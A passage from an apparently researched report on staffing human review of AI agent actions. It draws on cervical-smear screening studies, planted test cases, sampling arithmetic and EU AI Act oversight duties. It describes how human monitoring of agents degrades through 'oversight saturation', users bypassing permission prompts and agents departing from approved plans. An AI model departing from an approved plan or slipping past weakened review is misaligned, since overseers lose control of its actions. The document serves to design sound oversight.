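Elsheikh and colleagues tested what happens when screeners speed up. Over eight weeks, three screeners read 9,667 smears, first at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally with a personal goal about 15% above that. Other staff re-read every slide. The screeners went from 88 slides a day to 118, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides in which they found abnormalities fell from 10.4% to 8.6%, and the share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

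The size of the drop is uncertain. The three screeners' combined results give the 8.6%, but the paper's summary reports 8.3%, along with a count of 300 abnormal slides that would make it 9.7%. The rise in misses, from 11 slides in the first period to 21 in the last, could be chance, but the screeners' accounts make a real rise easier to believe. They said that they had begun to treat doubtful cells as normal, that two had used a timer to keep up the pace, and that they sometimes couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

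All of this was legal. About 20% of the slides in the fast period had a full reading, so under the FDA's counting method, 118 slides counted as only about 83 (118 × 0.7).

The American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day by that count. If a fifth of the slides need a full reading, that limit equals 100 actual slides (Elsheikh, 2015). The society also recommends at most seven hours of screening a day, with breaks that staff may not work through. It recommends a full reading of at least 15% of slides, or twice the share with abnormalities if that is higher. This minimum matters because a slide counts as 1.5 with a full reading and 0.5 without one, which gives staff an incentive to skip full readings.

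A newer system uses AI to choose cells and show them in a gallery. Hologic's instructions for it, *Genius™ Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius™ Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), count a gallery review as half a slide, so one person may review up to 200 cases a day. In Hologic's trial, teams using the AI detected 81.5% of high-grade abnormalities and cancers, compared with 74.0% by microscope alone, but their false alarms rose from 2.8% to 5.2%. When milder abnormalities also counted, detection rose by 17 percentage points at one laboratory and fell by seven at another.

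Hologic found no relation between its 12 screeners' typical time per case and their accuracy. But this comparison is between different people, some of whom may be fast because they are good. Elsheikh and colleagues watched the same people speed up, which is closer to what a workload limit has to prevent.

### What a cap on AI review would need

A limit of 100 slides is meaningful because most slides take a similar time, but the time needed for agent transcripts varies widely. In the earlier example, where nine cases in ten take ten minutes and the rest take two and a half hours, a limit of 20 cases a day could allow between 200 minutes and 50 hours of reading. The company would need to define a standard case, such as ten minutes of pure reading, and count a long transcript as 15 standard cases.

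Gutierrez proposed something similar for slides, with each screener's weights based on their measured times over the previous two to four weeks. But a screener who rushes would get lighter weights and could then be allowed to read even more. To limit this, Gutierrez suggests optionally keeping the weights within the range seen in a study of 102 screeners.

The company also has to know what share of bad cases people catch at a given pace. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, argued that laboratories should first choose the detection rate they want and then set the limit that achieves it. Suppose the invented company wants to catch 80% of bad cases and its reviewers need 24 minutes a case to do that. The supply estimate gives about 5.4 pure hours in an eight-hour day at work, so the limit is 13 cases a day for each reviewer.

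Cases reviewed with AI help need a separate count. Suppose checking an AI summary takes 12 minutes, and a full reading takes another 24 if the summary raises doubts. As with slides, the summaries then save time only if fewer than half of them lead to a full reading. A company that adopts such a rule should also copy the minimum share of full readings, and measure detection when reviewers use the summaries instead of assuming that the summaries point to the right passages.

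### Checking that the hours still produce review

A team can keep to its limit and still approve cases without reading them properly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call the underlying problem "oversight saturation", where agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Reviewers begin to trust the output too much, approve repeated requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need. Reid and colleagues warn that this can happen long before any particular failure gets through.

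Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. To see whether the load is sustainable, a team would track how long requests have been waiting, how many are approved per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they escalate or override, and how many planted errors they catch. Reid and colleagues give no figure for the maximum, so each team has to find its own from these measures.

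#### Planted cases

The most direct way to check the review is to plant cases with a known answer. Airports have long done this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. A review team can plant altered transcripts or commands, provided the commands can't run. If reviewers catch 80% of them in one quarter and 55% in the next, their hours are producing less effective review.

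The number of planted cases matters. To measure a detection rate of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the formula used for activity sampling gives

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62 cases

At 24 minutes each, these cases would take 25 hours, or 3% of the invented company's monthly supply. They are enough to judge the team as a whole, but each reviewer would get only about eight. A reviewer who catches 80% in the long run would still catch five or fewer out of eight about one month in five, so a manager should wait for several months of results before judging individuals.

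Planted cases make reviewers look better than they are if the cases are easier than real ones. Cytology's proficiency tests use slides on which about 90% of readers agree, and Moriarty saw little evidence that the tests had improved laboratories, though people had become better at taking them. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted cases by some oddity, such as a file name. If bad cases are normally very rare, planting many more could make reviewers more alert than usual. Reid and colleagues suggest also replaying past near misses, once someone has had time to establish the right answer.

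#### Blind second readings

A second reading of real cases can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict. The warning sign is a rise in approved cases that the second reader would have rejected.

Fresh reviewers in the running example miss 20 bad cases a month among roughly 1,900 good ones, so a 10% sample of what they approve contains only about two. Finding two one month and none the next is almost no evidence that review has changed. The second reader will also overlook some. Elsheikh and colleagues cite an estimate that re-reading catches only 30% of missed smears. At that rate, the real number of misses is more than three times the number found. Fewer disagreements can also mean that both readers have started to approve everything.

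#### Time per case

Some approvals come too quickly for the reviewer to have read the case. At 250 words a minute, a 6,000-word transcript takes 24 minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after two minutes has skipped most of it.

Smaller differences in review time are harder to interpret. Hologic's fastest screener took a median of 46 seconds per case, caught 92% of abnormal cases and correctly cleared 94% of normal ones. The slowest took 148 seconds and caught 98%, but correctly cleared only 73%. It's more useful to look for impossibly fast approvals and for reviewers whose own times fall as the queue grows.

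#### Approval rate

An approval rate close to 100% may be right if nearly all cases are safe. In the running example, 5% of escalated cases are bad. A reviewer who approves everything without looking has an approval rate of 100%, and one who catches 80% of the bad cases with no false alarms has a rate of 96%. If the second reviewer also flagged 10% of the good cases, the rate would fall to 86.5%, with no more bad cases caught. A manager therefore can't judge reviewers by approval rate alone, and setting a target for it would encourage reviewers to reject cases at random. A sudden rise in the rate during a busy week is more informative, if the mix of cases hasn't changed.

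The rate also leaves out requests that people no longer receive. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A team should count the actions exempted in these ways as part of its unread work.

#### Trends within a shift

If reviewers catch fewer planted cases late in the day, shorter sessions or a change of task may help. Splitting the 62 monthly cases between early and late hours leaves 31 in each group, so the difference between two catch rates near 80% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Six months of results would reduce it to about eight points.

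The company should plant cases at random times and compare the same people early and late, because the staff or the work may be different in the evening. It should not use the number of cases flagged to measure detection, because a fall may only mean fewer false alarms, as it mostly did in English breast screening.

### When there are too few hours

The invented company needs 910 pure hours a month and has 805. To keep its eight reviewers at 80% utilisation, it can give them only 644 hours of work. The table shows what each way of closing all or part of this gap would involve.

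| Choice | What changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | The team grows from 8 to 12 | Four more salaries, and time to train the newcomers |
| Higher escalation threshold | The monitor escalates 1.4% of tasks instead of 2% | 600 suspicious cases go unread |
| Random sampling | People read a random 1,400 of the 2,000 cases | 600 go unread, including some of the most suspicious |
| Reviewing plans | People approve one plan instead of many steps | An agent may depart from its plan |
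| Automated first check | Another AI system clears 600 cases | Nobody sees its mistakes without an audit |
| Slower AI output | Agents carry out 70,000 tasks instead of 100,000 | The company loses 30,000 tasks a month |
| Refusing unreviewed actions | The system refuses the 600 actions nobody can review | About 570 of them would have been harmless |

The higher threshold cuts demand to 637 hours, or 79% of supply. It adds 600 unread cases to the 98,000 tasks a month that nobody read before. If bad cases are as common among the 600 as among the rest, 30 of them are bad, and fresh reviewers would have caught 24.

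The company could save about as many hours by reading all 2,000 cases for 17 minutes each, with second readings and adjudications cut in proportion. By the diminishing-returns curve used earlier, reviewers would catch about 71 of the 100 bad cases, compared with 56 if the company dropped 600 cases at random and reviewers read the rest for 24 minutes each. Raising the threshold would catch more than shorter readings only if the monitor ranks cases well enough to leave no more than about 11 bad ones among the 600 dropped. The company can estimate that number from past verdicts. If reviewers need half an hour of background reading before they can see the faults, shorter readings would catch far fewer bad cases than the curve predicts.

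Random sampling catches fewer bad tasks than reading the most suspicious ones, but it can show what the monitor misses. Suppose reviewers read 100 random tasks out of the 98,600 that the monitor no longer escalates and find nothing wrong. The 95% upper limit on the share of bad tasks is then about 3%, so there could still be almost 3,000 bad tasks a month. Reading 300 tasks and finding nothing wrong lowers the limit to about 1%, but takes 120 hours. A small random sample is therefore useful mainly for detecting widespread failures, and a company that wants to detect rarer faults has to pool many months of readings.

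Reviewing plans helps most where agents repeatedly interrupt people for permission. Approving 20 steps at a minute each takes 20 minutes, while a reviewer might read the plan for the whole task in five. People may also read plans more carefully, as the rejection rates in Claude Code suggest. But the software has to stop the agent if it leaves the approved plan, and people still need to check the riskiest steps.

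An automated check can return difficult situations to a person. Claude Code, for example, goes back to manual approval if its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Clearing 600 cases automatically would save less than 30% of the reading time if the remaining cases were the hardest.

Slowing the agents is the simplest short-term answer because every escalated case still gets reviewed and no new staff are needed. Reid and colleagues recommend adding delays or pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds reviewers' capacity. But slowing the agents may also be the hardest choice to defend in a company that bought them to get more work done. Refusing unreviewed actions, the default in Besanson's framework, loses fewer tasks but stops some halfway.

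Hiring avoids these losses but takes months. Until the new staff are ready, the company could let agents go ahead with low-risk, reversible actions and hold the others for a person to review. Reid and colleagues recommend this division, and it means the unreviewed cases are those where mistakes are easiest to correct.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment and critical infrastructure. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these requirements. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, and on 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and machinery.

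Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to make effective human oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This rule sets the number of readers per case in the demand formula at two.

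Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

Neither article mentions time per case or a maximum workload. Article 14 does require oversight measures in proportion to the risk, and "necessary support" could reasonably include enough hours to do the job, but a regulator would have to argue for that reading. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and paying too little attention to how design and context cause the bias. A reviewer's workload is part of that context, and the deployer controls it.

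The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 don't fill the gap. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that they cover only which systems count as high-risk, and that guidance on the duties themselves will follow. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that, under the draft, putting a person in the process doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, which matters for staffing.

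A provider's instructions for use could still set a workload limit. Article 14 lets providers identify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions. US federal rules similarly require laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for screening devices, including the half-slide count and the daily maximum. The provider of a high-risk AI system could state how many cases one person may review in an hour, ideally with the detection rate measured at that pace.
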